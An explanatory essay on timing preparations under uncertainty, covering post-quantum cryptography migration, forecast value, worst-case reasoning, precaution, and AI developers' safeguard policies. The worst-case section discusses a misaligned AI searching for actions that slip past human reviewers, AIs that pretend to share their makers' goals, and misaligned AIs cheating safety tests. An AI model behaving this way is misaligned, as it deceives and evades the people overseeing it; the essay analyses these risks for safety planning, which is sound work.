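A deadline is only useful if planners know when to start. If a technique has to be ready by 2029 and takes five years to develop, work should have begun in 2024. Replacing the world's encryption is an unusually good example because experts have published forecasts of the danger and governments have published dates for completing the work.

Much of the internet relies on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key without already sharing one. Its security depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a useful amount of time. A large quantum computer, which uses the physics of very small systems to do certain calculations far faster, could solve them. In *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, Mosca (2015) warned that organisations have to replace this cryptography before anyone builds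 such a machine, and even earlier if the information must stay confidential for a long time. The replacement is post-quantum cryptography, which uses problems that quantum computers are not expected to solve efficiently either.

The information has to move earlier because an attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them once the machine exists. Michele Mosca's slides from 2017, *Update on the quantum threat and mitigation timelines and managing quantum risk*, express the timing with three numbers. X is how many years a secret must last, Y is how many years the migration to new encryption will take, and Z is how many years remain until someone can break the old encryption. If

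X + Y > Z,

it is time to worry. Someone may send a secret on the last day before the migration finishes, Y years from now, and it then has to stay secret for another X years. If Y alone is greater than Z, the systems fail before their replacements are ready, and Mosca's slides offer no quick fix for that.

Official dates supply Y. In Britain, *Timelines for migration to post-quantum cryptography*, from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), asks organisations to work out by 2028 what they need to replace, move their highest-priority systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. The United States also began with 2035, a target for sensitive federal systems that the law firm Skadden (2026) traces to a memorandum President Biden issued in May 2022. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, shortened the schedule for the most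 important civilian systems, requiring agencies to use post-quantum methods for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031.

Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, a survey of 26 experts dated March 2026, gives estimates for Z. It puts the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer at 28% to 49% within ten years and 51% to 70% within fifteen. The figures are ranges because each expert chose a range of probabilities.

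The new deadline, the end of 2030, is four and a half years after the executive order. For a federal record that must stay secret for ten years, X + Y is therefore 14.5 years, and a record sent just before the deadline must stay secret until the end of 2040. The survey's estimate of the chance of a code-breaking machine by about then is 51% to 70%, so even if the agency meets the deadline, that record is more likely than not to become readable too soon. If the record only needs to stay secret for five years, X + Y is 9.5 years and the chance is still roughly 28% to 49%. Under the old deadline of 2035, a ten-year record would have had to stay secret until 2045.

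Mosca's inequality treats Z as a single number, but the survey gives a distribution, so a planner has to choose a percentile, and the newsvendor rule can supply one. If lateness is nine times as bad as earliness, the rule selects the 10th percentile. Suppose that is about five years away. This is a guess, but the survey's previous edition gives it some support. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) found an average probability of about 14% that Z falls within five years, using the top of each expert's range. Secrets that must last ten years then needed protection five years ago. That date has passed, so the answer is to finish migrating as early as is feasible, as in the total-loss example.

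The NCSC's guidance explains why that takes years. Large organisations often don't know where all their encryption is, particularly in old systems that grew haphazardly. Some industrial devices are hard to reach and impossible to upgrade. The technical standards were also unfinished, with final versions for important internet protocols expected around 2027. Going too fast is dangerous too, because badly configured encryption may keep working while giving weaker protection than its owners believe. Mosca also warned in the 2017 slides that a rushed migration would be expensive, disruptive and vulnerable to attack. In the total-loss model, haste raises C(d) and can also reduce the loss that the work prevents.

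A digital signature proves that a message or a piece of software comes from the right source. Recording one today doesn't help an attacker who can only forge it in 2038, by which time the owner may have replaced the system, so X is close to zero for most signatures. That fits the extra year in the executive order. Equipment with the checking method built in is an exception. If a device accepts only updates signed with an old algorithm and stays in service for fifteen years, its working life takes the place of X. By the survey's figures, a device like that bought at the end of 2026 has a better than even chance of still being in service when attackers can forge its updates.

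This makes the purchasing date more urgent than the replacement date. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) announced in October that all new commercial national security systems must be able to support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and that older systems that can't must be retired by 2030.

### A threat from outside the forecast

The encryption deadline moved again for two companies on 5 December 2026, for reasons unrelated to quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards chosen by NIST, the US standards agency.

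The companies withheld their methods and did not identify the affected algorithms, so outsiders can't estimate how soon an attacker could exploit the flaws. Three days earlier, the NSA (2026) had urged national security agencies to speed up their migration, describing the discoveries as a threat alongside quantum computing. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA and two other agencies also denied that there was an "immediate and widespread threat".

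The experts in Mosca and Piani's survey answered a question about quantum computers, and the discovery doesn't show that they answered it badly. But their answer isn't the whole of Z, because an attacker needs only one way to break the encryption. Z is the time until the first such method works, so leaving out a possible method always makes the forecast too late. Suppose quantum computers have a 28% chance of breaking the encryption within ten years, and a mathematical attack has a 20% chance (an invented figure). If the two are independent, the chance that neither succeeds is 0.72 × 0.80 = 0.576, so the chance that at least one does is about 42%.

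The June executive order has the same gap, since the only danger it describes is quantum computing. Five weeks later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described researchers using an AI model to find a much stronger attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, so there was no need to panic, but the results were a reason to stop treating quantum computers as the only thing that could set the date to plan for.

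People who had planned for quantum computers were partly lucky. The newly found weaknesses don't affect the fix they were already installing, which uses different mathematics, so their work helped with this problem too. However, the new standards have their own uncertainty. Otto reports that Anthropic had released separate research earlier that week on the mathematics behind two of them. Anthropic found no practical way to break them but said it was "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. An organisation that ties itself permanently to the new algorithms could face another decade of work if someone breaks those too.

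The better preparation is cryptographic agility, which means building systems so that their owners can change the algorithm without rebuilding everything else. It helps whichever algorithm fails, because it shortens Y for every later emergency. The NSA recommends it, along with enough spare memory and processing power for algorithms that nobody has designed yet.

Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. Google's target is 2029, and American civilian agencies have until the end of 2030 for keys. Some of the difference must come from governments having more and older systems to migrate. But the two AI companies cut years from their schedules once they had strong enough reasons to hurry, which shows that an official deadline isn't the shortest possible lead time.

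Both companies have also tried to make Z longer by restricting access to the findings and strengthening the safeguards on their models. They don't expect this to work for ever, and they point out that laboratories outside America are also doing research. The head of the NCSC still recommended a measured pace for most users, but asked organisations with sensitive data or complicated systems to go faster. That advice is reasonable if being late would do much more harm to those organisations than to most users.

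### What a better forecast is worth

In *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022), Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, doubted that improving the forecast was worth a lot of effort, even though so much depends on it. He argued that forecasting research had already served its most useful purpose, persuading people that AGI this century was a serious possibility, and that one more survey was unlikely to change the minds of those who still weren't persuaded.

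He mainly argued that most of the work was needed whichever plausible date turned out to be right. Companies should assess the risks of their systems more rigorously, governments should start regulating, and good people should go to work in both. He also doubted that knowing a date in advance helps as much as people expect. He and his colleagues had confidently and correctly predicted that AI would get much better at language and images between 2020 and 2022, but this didn't prepare them "*that* much". They still had to examine each system when it appeared, and they couldn't have foreseen some of the risks. In about a decade in AI policy, he had seen few cases where a more confident forecast would have made much difference.

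The December discovery partly supports him. The companies learned about the weaknesses by testing their models, and they could not have learned which cryptography to replace from any forecast of when AI would reach some general level of ability.

Brundage accepted that plans should differ between extremes such as one year and 100 years, which he could treat as unusual cases in 2022. By late 2026, some forecasters thought AI might well arrive before 2028, while others still expected it around the middle of the century. The range of forecasts now includes his one-year extreme, so his exception applies to much more of the disagreement than it did when he wrote.

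He also said what would change his mind, including realistic cases in which a different forecast leads to a substantially different policy. Funding for slow projects looks like such a case. Some people want to develop genetic techniques for having more intelligent children, partly in the hope that those children will be better at making AI safe. The children would need about twenty years to grow up. One advocate reports hearing from several funders that AGI is coming too soon for this to matter, and replies that it matters a great deal whether the chance of AGI within twenty years is 90% or 40%. That point is sound, even if one doubts the project because more intelligent people might simply build dangerous AI faster. The chance of having the full twenty years is 10% in the first case and 60% in the second, which is six times as high.

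A funder can calculate how much it is worth to know which of two AGI estimates is right. Suppose a twenty-year project costs $10 million and is worth $50 million if AGI hasn't arrived by the end, and nothing otherwise. If the chance of AGI is 90%, the expected return is $5 million and the funder should refuse. If it is 40%, the expected return is $30 million and the funder should pay. A funder who thinks the two estimates equally likely to be right will use 65%, expect a return of $17.5 million and pay, for an expected gain of $7.5 million. If the funder could first find out which estimate was right, it would gain $20 million half the time and nothing the other half, for an average of $10 million. Knowing which is right is therefore worth $2.5 million. A real forecast is worth less because it only shifts the odds.

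The funder should pay at either figure if the project were worth $150 million, and refuse at either if it were worth $15 million. In both cases the better forecast would be worth nothing, because it wouldn't change the decision. Brundage thought much of AI policy was like this. A company that should already be writing its emergency procedures as fast as it can doesn't need a more precise date. His argument is weaker for projects that take decades, and for any decision where the case for going ahead is about as strong as the case for giving up.

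Waiting for a better forecast also has a drawback. Ord argues in the Forethought essay that the uncertainty probably won't clear up until transformative AI is nearly here, when there will be time only for blunt, hurried responses. If Ord is right, a funder who delays a twenty-year project by five years in the hope of a clearer date will learn little from the wait, and the project will finish before AGI only if AGI is at least twenty-five years away, rather than twenty.

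## When to assume the worst case

A safety team that has chosen a deadline of 2029 must also make assumptions about how capable the AI will be, how hard it will be to make safe, and how much warning people will get before it becomes dangerous. Sometimes the team should assume the worst plausible case. There are several reasons to do so, and they hold under different conditions.

Buck Shlegeris's *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) sets out these reasons. Shlegeris, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote the essay after noticing that he had been confusing two of them. He also passes on a suggestion by Mary Phuong, another AI safety researcher, to separate the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to work on the cases where they do, even if those cases are unlikely.

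### When the worst is likely

Very rare disasters become likely if something is searching for them. Suppose a company has ten clever people check every action that an AI proposes, and one action in a million would both cause a disaster and get past them. An AI that chose at random would almost never choose one of these actions. But a misaligned AI that could examine ten million actions would find ten of them on average, and would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of finding none. Shlegeris thinks worst-case reasoning is right here, and that pointing out how few actions are harmful doesn't refute it. A critic has to show that nothing is searching, or that the harmful actions don't exist or are too hard to find.

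Things can also go badly without an opponent, because most of the possible results are bad. Developers train an AI by adjusting it automatically until it performs well. Evan Hubinger and colleagues have argued that this process has more ways to reach an AI that only pretends to share its makers' goals than one that does share them. Unlike an opponent, though, training isn't aimed at producing a dangerous AI, so the risk depends on how common dangerous AIs are among those it might produce. If half of them were safe, the developers would have a 50% chance of getting a safe one. Disagreements about this risk are factual, and should focus on the percentage.

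These are the two reasons that Shlegeris had confused, and the difference affects how much a safety test reduces risk. Suppose training produces a misaligned AI half the time, and a test catches nine in ten of those while passing every safe one. Of 100 AIs, 55 pass and 5 of those are misaligned, so the test cuts the risk from 50% to about 9%. If instead every misaligned AI knows ten ways to cheat the test and the company blocks nine, they can all still pass by using the tenth, and the risk stays at 50%.

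When there are many possible failures, at least one can be likely to happen even if each is unlikely. Shlegeris gives the example of a terrorist who joins the team labelling an AI's training data and poisons it. He doesn't think this is likely, but he guesses that there are about 100 other scenarios as plausible as this one. If each had a 1% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With a 0.1% chance each, it would be about 10%. Some people call looking for such failures "Murphyjitsu", after Murphy's law that anything that can go wrong will. It makes sense when any single failure could ruin the result and most of them are easy to prevent.

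Ryan Greenblatt added that people are generally too optimistic about their plans. Psychologists call one form of this optimism the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. Such optimism is a reason to correct a forecast by about as much as past forecasts were wrong, which may be a far smaller correction than assuming the worst case. A team whose projects usually take 50% longer than planned should allow three years for a two-year project.

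### Working on the hard cases anyway

Cryptographers who design a way to send secret messages often assume that an eavesdropper reads everything, although most messages have no eavesdropper. According to Shlegeris, they do this because a method that works against a constant eavesdropper also works in every easier situation. If no such method exists, they learn that they have to keep eavesdroppers out in some other way. Similarly, some AI researchers design safety methods that don't rely on tools for inspecting what happens inside a model, even though they may well expect to have such tools.

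One reader added in the comments that the worst case is often much easier to think about than average performance, because it doesn't require knowing how often each situation will occur. Another said that worst-case assumptions are useful in modular design. If a component works whatever the rest of the system does, engineers can change the rest without checking that component again.

Assuming the worst case is useful only if the hard version of the problem has a solution. One researcher in the comments expected most worst-case assumptions to make the AI problem impossible, and was more hopeful that methods based on real systems would also work on later ones. In machine learning, no method can predict well in every conceivable world, because some worlds have no pattern to learn. Others replied that researchers can still set an achievable worst-case goal, such as never doing much worse than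 the best available method. But even the best plan for the worst case may do terribly in it.

Software engineers often plan for a case between the average and the worst. They might require 99% of a website's requests to finish within a second. Planning for the 10th percentile of an arrival date is the same kind of choice.

Another reason to work on unlikely cases is that effort may make more difference there. Shlegeris imagines that humanity's chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

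p = 1 / (1 + e^(h − x)).

Here x is the amount of progress on making AI safe and h is the difficulty of the problem. Progress raises p at a rate of p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% but 0.0099 when p is 1% or 99%. The same work therefore helps about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1% or 99%.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that the problem is easy, in which case the risk of catastrophe is 1%, and a 10% chance that it is hard, in which case the risk is 50%. Work aimed at the easy case is worth 0.9 × 0.0099, or about 0.009 per unit of progress. Work aimed at the hard case is worth 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, almost three times as much. The researcher should concentrate on the hard case, even though the total risk is only about 6%.

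This argument favours the middle of the curve rather than the worst case, so a researcher who thinks catastrophe is 99% likely should work on the possibility that the problem is easier than it looks. A commenter added that the middle isn't always best. If everyone else is already working on it, someone may do more good by working on an unstudied case with a 90% risk, and cases with a 10% risk may be easier to make progress on.

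### Maximin and the precautionary principle

The best-known decision rule that doesn't use probabilities is maximin, which is to choose the act whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* shows why this can't be right in general. Suppose one option is worth 7 if things go well and 6 if they go badly, and another is worth 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first, because 6 is more than 5. This holds even if things have a 99% chance of going well, when the first option has an expected value of 6.99 and the second 14.9.

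The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower use of the rule in *Ethics and Global Climate Change* (2004). He takes his conditions from John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice. The people choosing must have no probabilities for the outcomes, or good reason to doubt the ones they have. They must care little about gaining more than the safe option offers, and the other options must risk outcomes they can't accept. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gardiner added in a 2006 paper that the outcomes must be realistic, which stops people from planning around every disaster they can imagine.

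Gardiner presents this as the core of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before science has fully established the danger. He thinks there is a reasonable case that climate change meets the conditions. Nobody knows the probability of some abrupt changes, and a few could be catastrophic. The estimated cost of stabilising emissions was about 2% of world output, which people might consider small compared with the harm from a catastrophe.

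A permanent ban on advanced AI is harder to justify under Gardiner's conditions for assuming the worst case. Extinction is unacceptable, and forecasters disagree so much that people can reasonably doubt any single probability. But the argument also requires that people care little about the gains they would give up, and many care a great deal about the medicines and wealth that AI might bring. Locking the computers that store a dangerous model gives up far less of these gains, so Gardiner's argument supports it much better.

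In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance. If the principle forbids any step that might cause harm, it forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between, because each creates some risk. A regulator who approves a drug quickly may expose patients to side effects, while one who waits leaves sick people without treatment. Sunstein thinks the principle seems useful only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They feel losses more than missed gains, for instance, and tend to think of nature as harmless.

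Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. This answer works well for asbestos but less well for extinction, which could follow from either choice. Humanity could ban advanced AI and still die out in an engineered pandemic that AI might have helped to stop. If extinction is the worst outcome of both options, maximin ranks them as equally bad even if one is a hundred times more likely to lead to it, so choosing between them requires probabilities.

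Cautious rules can also contradict each other. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson described a dying lake that a chemical might save. Losing the lake counts as a loss of 12, and the chemical's harm to animals that drink the water counts as a loss of 5. Adding the chemical risks losing 17, while doing nothing risks losing 12, so someone following maximin would do nothing. Another rule, minimax regret, compares each result with the best one possible in the same circumstances and picks the option whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. Doing nothing loses 7 more than necessary if the chemical would have worked, while adding it loses 5 more than necessary if it makes no difference. Someone following minimax regret would therefore add it.

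Martin Peterson went further, arguing that every serious version of the precautionary principle conflicts with reasonable conditions on rational choice. Critics answered that he had assumed people can rank all outcomes and compare their likelihoods, which is often impossible in the cases precaution is meant for. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends his results to many of those cases, so defenders of the principle can't rely on that answer alone.

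Planners can give bad outcomes extra weight without looking only at the worst one. Lara Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, proposes a rule that still uses probabilities. For an option with two possible results, its value is

worse result + r(p) × (better result − worse result).

Here p is the chance of the better result, and r adjusts it for the planner's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. One of Buchak's cautious examples uses r(p) = p², which gives a 50% chance of the better result a weight of 25%. When the safer option is worth 7 or 6 and the riskier one 15 or 5, expected value favours the safer option only if the chance of the better result is below 11%. Using r(p) = p² raises that threshold to 33%, and maximin favours the safer option at any probability.

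Buchak argues that people who choose on behalf of future generations should give bad outcomes as much weight as a reasonable person could, because they don't know how much risk those generations would accept. Attitudes to risk matter most for a one-time gamble whose possible results differ very widely, such as an existential risk. Unlike maximin, though, her rule still excludes precautions whose drawbacks outweigh the protection they give.

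### Caution added to caution

Planners can also exaggerate a danger by accident when they combine several assumptions that each seem sensible. Nichols and Zeckhauser found this in the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimates of cancer risk (*The Perils of Prudence*, 1986). To estimate the greatest risk to any individual, the agency assumed that some people never left the most polluted spot near a factory in their whole lives, even for school or work. It also chose cautious values for how much pollution the factory released and how strongly the chemical caused cancer. If a risk is the product of five factors and an analyst doubles each one, the result is 32 times too high.

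Percentiles compound in a similar way. Suppose a team estimates the hours of safety testing a model needs by multiplying the number of dangerous behaviours, the tests per behaviour and the hours per test. The three factors are independent and equally uncertain, and each is lognormally distributed, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. The team wants only a 5% chance of underestimating the work, so it sets each factor at its 95th percentile.

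On the logarithmic scale, each factor is 1.645 standard deviations above its median. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, so the total is 3 × 1.645 = 4.935 single-factor standard deviations above its median. The spread of the total is only √3 = 1.732 times that of one factor, because independent uncertainties partly cancel. This puts the team's estimate 4.935 / 1.732 = 2.85 standard deviations above the median for the whole job, near the 99.8th percentile. The chance of needing more time is about 1 in 450, but the team was aiming for 1 in 20. Setting each factor at about its 83rd percentile would have given the intended result.

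If each of the three factors has a 95th percentile ten times its median, the team prepares for 1,000 times the median amount of work. If the factors are independent, the 95th percentile for the amount of work is about 54 times the median. The error is smaller if the factors rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of each pair, the team's estimate is near the 98th percentile, and with perfect correlation it is at the 95th. A team planning for AI should check whether its factors are correlated, because very fast progress could make a system more capable and shorten the warning at the same time.

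Exaggerating every danger by the same amount would keep them in the right order, but exaggerating some more than others can send help to the wrong place. Suppose scientists know that risk A will give cancer to 1 person in 20,000. They are less sure about risk B, which has a 90% chance of being 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance of being 1 in 10,000. If a million people face both risks, the expected number of cancers is 50 from A and 19 from B, but assuming the worst case raises B's figure to 100 and ranks it above A.

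| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the worst case | 50 | 100 |
| Expected cases | 50 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19 |

A regulator who can remove only one risk and plans for the worst case will choose B, preventing 19 cases on average instead of 50. The uncertainty about B is still a reason to study it. If a study could first show which risk was larger, the regulator would remove that one and prevent 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 55 cases on average.

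Nichols and Zeckhauser describe a decision that this nearly affected. The agency wanted to reduce lead in petrol, and critics warned that doing so might increase benzene, which causes cancer. The agency had estimated the benzene risk from workers whose exposure was more than a thousand times the public's, but for lead it had counted only harms documented near everyday levels. Even so, it estimated fewer than four benzene cases a year from service stations, while the lead reduction might prevent 5,000 deaths a year from heart disease and strokes. Further analysis also suggested that the change would probably reduce benzene.

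They recommend basing most health decisions on the expected risk. Someone who thinks a death from cancer is worse than other deaths should give each one more weight, but shouldn't overstate its probability. People buy fire insurance without assuming that their children are certain to play with matches. Likewise, planners should count the enormous harm of extinction in the value they assign to that outcome. If they also inflate its probability, they count the harm twice.

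Adam Finkel, a researcher at the think tank Resources for the Future, answered critics of cautious estimates in an article adapted from a 1989 paper. He agreed that uneven caution distorts priorities, but thought many of the estimates were more reasonable than they looked. Some assessments left out whole sources of harm, such as chemicals people inhale while showering, and most ignored that some people are much more sensitive than others. A cautious assumption elsewhere might only make up for these gaps.

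Finkel also pointed out that very high values can matter a lot even when they are unlikely. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, the average level of radon, a radioactive gas, was about 10 picocuries per litre, but only about 20% of the homes were above that level, because a few very contaminated homes raised the average. The safety testing example is similar, in that the expected amount of work is about 19 times the median. A team that plans for the median of each factor will therefore fall far short of the average need, though the team that used three 95th percentiles prepared for about 53 times the average.

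A "best estimate" therefore still involves a judgement about which mistake is worse. Finkel wanted analysts to show the whole distribution so officials could choose openly how cautious to be. The US agency had recently cut its risk estimate for methylene chloride, a solvent then used to decaffeinate coffee, by a factor of nine. Another analysis found that a 95th-percentile estimate might have required the agency to raise the figure by half.

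Nichols and Zeckhauser also wanted scientists to give the probability of each estimate, so the two sides are closer than they first seem. An AI safety team can follow both by keeping the full range of uncertainty for each factor, combining the ranges, and choosing one cautious percentile at the end. The team can use the newsvendor rule to set that percentile, based on how bad it would be to prepare too much or too little.

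### Safeguards against what nobody can rule out

In May 2025, Anthropic applied the third level of safeguards in its policy, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to its new AI model Claude Opus 4 as a "precautionary and provisional" step. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from giving substantial help to people making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to stop criminals from stealing the model. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 was capable enough to need them, but unlike with every earlier model, it couldn't clearly rule this out.

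The rule changes what a company has to prove. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force let the company use its ordinary safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the danger threshold, so uncertain results led to stronger protection. Anthropic assumed the most dangerous level that its tests couldn't exclude. This wasn't the worst imaginable case, because the company had ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4.

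This fits Gardiner's conditions fairly well. The probability was unclear, the possible harm was extreme but realistic, and Anthropic gave up little by adding the safeguards. It expected the filters that block dangerous answers to add only moderate computing costs, though they would sometimes stop legitimate questions. It could also remove the safeguards if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company started preparing the safeguards before it had a model that needed them, which gave it time to test them.

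OpenAI uses a similar rule, with danger levels called "High" and "Critical". In 2025, it treated one of its GPT-5 models as High for biological and chemical risks, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. That December, the company said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Its models' score on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. By July 2026, OpenAI was treating all three models in a new family, including the cheapest, as High in both areas, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

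The rule had a harder test the following month. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, was Critical. It had reached that conclusion only the night before. It tightened its security and paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

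OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed on 3 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. If the company had waited for proof, its staff could have spent up to four more weeks using the model without the stronger controls. The August decision would have been reasonable even if Astra had turned out to be less capable, since it interrupted only some of the work, and only briefly.

Deciding whether to release Astra was harder because either choice was risky. Attackers could misuse the model, but defenders could use it to find and fix flaws first. OpenAI planned to release it generally but limit its most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers at first, then widen access for defensive work. Sunstein's objection applies here because a rule against any possible harm would have forbidden both releasing the model and withholding it, so OpenAI had to compare the two risks.

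A safeguard that a company adopts until it knows more may become permanent. In *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0*, Anthropic (2026) says that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't make a strong case that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials could provide better evidence, but more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The same uncertainty weakened Anthropic's case for asking governments and other companies to act.

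The rule is also much easier to follow when the safeguards are practical. Anthropic could introduce ASL-3 alone, but it warns that the protections for more capable models may be impossible for a single company. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, considers it better to admit such limits than to retain promises the company won't follow.

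Admitting that a model might be dangerous doesn't make it safer. If a company can't rule out a danger and can't build the protection against it, assuming the worst means it must choose between holding the model back and accepting the risk. To choose, it has to estimate how likely the danger is and what its rivals will do if it holds back.

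## The argument for working on early arrival even if it is unlikely

Preparing too late can do much more harm than preparing too early, which is one reason to prepare for early arrival. Cotton-Barratt (2015) gave another in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. If advanced AI comes early, few people will have worked on making it safe, so each of them will have made more difference. It could therefore be better to work on the early scenario even if it is several times less likely.

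Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, compared the problem of roughly human-level AI arriving "soon", within twenty years (by 2035), with the problem of it arriving "later", during the fifty years after that. He left out even later dates because work done in 2015 would probably matter less to them. He wrote that almost everyone agreed "later" was much more likely.

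### From the premises to a ratio

The argument depends on uncertainty about the date, because nobody would prepare for AI arriving in 2030 if they knew it was coming in 2060. It also depends on diminishing returns, meaning that each extra year of research helps less than the year before. Preparation for early arrival will also receive less work in total, because there is less time to do it and because the field will probably be bigger and the world richer by the time a late AI arrives.

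Only people who are already working, or soon will be, can help if the risk arrives early, while today's schoolchildren will also be able to help if it arrives late. This matters because research has diminishing returns: the first year of it reduces the risk more than the thousandth, so a researcher does more good when few others are working on the problem.

Cotton-Barratt also thought people have a better idea of what would help if AI comes soon, because the systems and companies will have had less time to change.

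The first model turns these premises into numbers. The value of an extra unit of work on a problem is

v = p × m,

where p is the chance of facing the problem and m is the chance that the extra unit solves it. He estimated m as n / r. Here r is all the work that the problem will have received by the time people need the solution, and n is the relevance of work done now, compared with work done when AI is nearly here. Dividing the value of "soon" work by the value of "later" work gives

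v(soon) / v(later) = p(soon) / p(later) × n(soon) / n(later) × r(later) / r(soon).

The last fraction has "later" on top because a unit of work is worth less when the total is larger. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of each ratio from researchers at FHI. The median estimates were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early problem, and that the late problem would receive 10 times as much work. Their product is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on the early problem was about three times as valuable, even though that problem was less than a quarter as likely.

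### Why each extra year might help less

The formula n / r assumes diminishing returns in which the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the work done. Cotton-Barratt justified this assumption in an earlier essay, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. The essay considers problems such as economical fusion power, whose difficulty people don't know even to the nearest factor of ten. In the simplest version, people get nothing until they have done enough work to solve the problem.

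Someone who is this ignorant might think that a problem is as likely to need between 100 and 1,000 researcher-years as between 1,000 and 10,000. If the answer lies somewhere between x and y, with equal probability for each tenfold step, the chance of having solved the problem after z researcher-years is

log(z / x) / log(y / x).

With a range of 100 to 100,000 researcher-years, the chance is one-third after 1,000 and two-thirds after 10,000. Each doubling adds about 10 percentage points. Doubling from 1,000 takes 1,000 more researcher-years and doubling from 10,000 takes 10,000 more, so a researcher-year is worth a tenth as much at the higher level, which is where the 1 / r comes from.

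The essay also says the formula can fail when a problem involves a large, predictable amount of routine work as well as a puzzle of unknown difficulty. Suppose making AI safe takes at least 1,000 researcher-years of routine testing, and the early scenario will see only 500 in total. An extra researcher-year in that scenario would achieve nothing, however neglected the problem is. A similar difficulty arises if the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as work increases. Some problems may also be impossible, but this changes the comparison only if one problem is more likely to be impossible than the other.

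There is some evidence for logarithmic returns across whole fields. In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt pointed out that the number of new drugs approved in the United States had grown roughly linearly while research spending grew exponentially. This is what we would expect if returns were logarithmic, although he accepted that the pattern may have other causes. He expected returns to be higher at the very start of a field and lower at its end. He cited a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors rose with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in young ones.

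AI safety was a young field in 2015, so the exception may have applied to it. If success rises with the square root of total work, a marginal unit is worth 1 / √r, and a tenfold difference in total work makes only a 3.2-fold difference in its value. The same median estimates then give 0.22 × 1.5 × 3.2, or about 1, so changing the shape of the curve removes the advantage of early work. Cotton-Barratt warned in an appendix that the logarithm was doing "quite a bit of work".

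### When work attracts more work

The first model assumes that a year of research today has no effect on how much research other people do. Cotton-Barratt considered this its most doubtful assumption, and built a second model at the opposite extreme, in which the total work on each problem grows exponentially. Raising the total by 1% today leaves it 1% higher in every later year, because the extra work attracts more people.

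With logarithmic returns, an extra 1% adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the total is 1,000 researcher-years or 100,000. The model therefore doesn't care how much work each problem will eventually receive. It only matters how much effort it takes to add 1% now, and this depends on the work done so far, h. If people have put 100 researcher-years into the early problem and 300 into the late one, another researcher-year raises the first total by 1% and the second by a third of a percent. The comparison becomes

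v(soon) / v(later) = p(soon) / p(later) × h(later) / h(soon).

The median estimate was that the late problem had received 3 times as much work as the early one. This gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the late problem was about one and a half times as valuable.

Cotton-Barratt thought the growth assumptions favoured late arrival and were probably unrealistic, since no field can grow exponentially for seventy years. He expected the truth to lie between the two models. One practical lesson was that people preparing for late arrival should choose work that brings others into the field. For a researcher with that aim, writing a good textbook may be more useful than proving another theorem.

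### A handful of estimates

The figures came from very few people, all at the same institute.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI soon ÷ chance of AI later | 8 | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of present work, soon ÷ later | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
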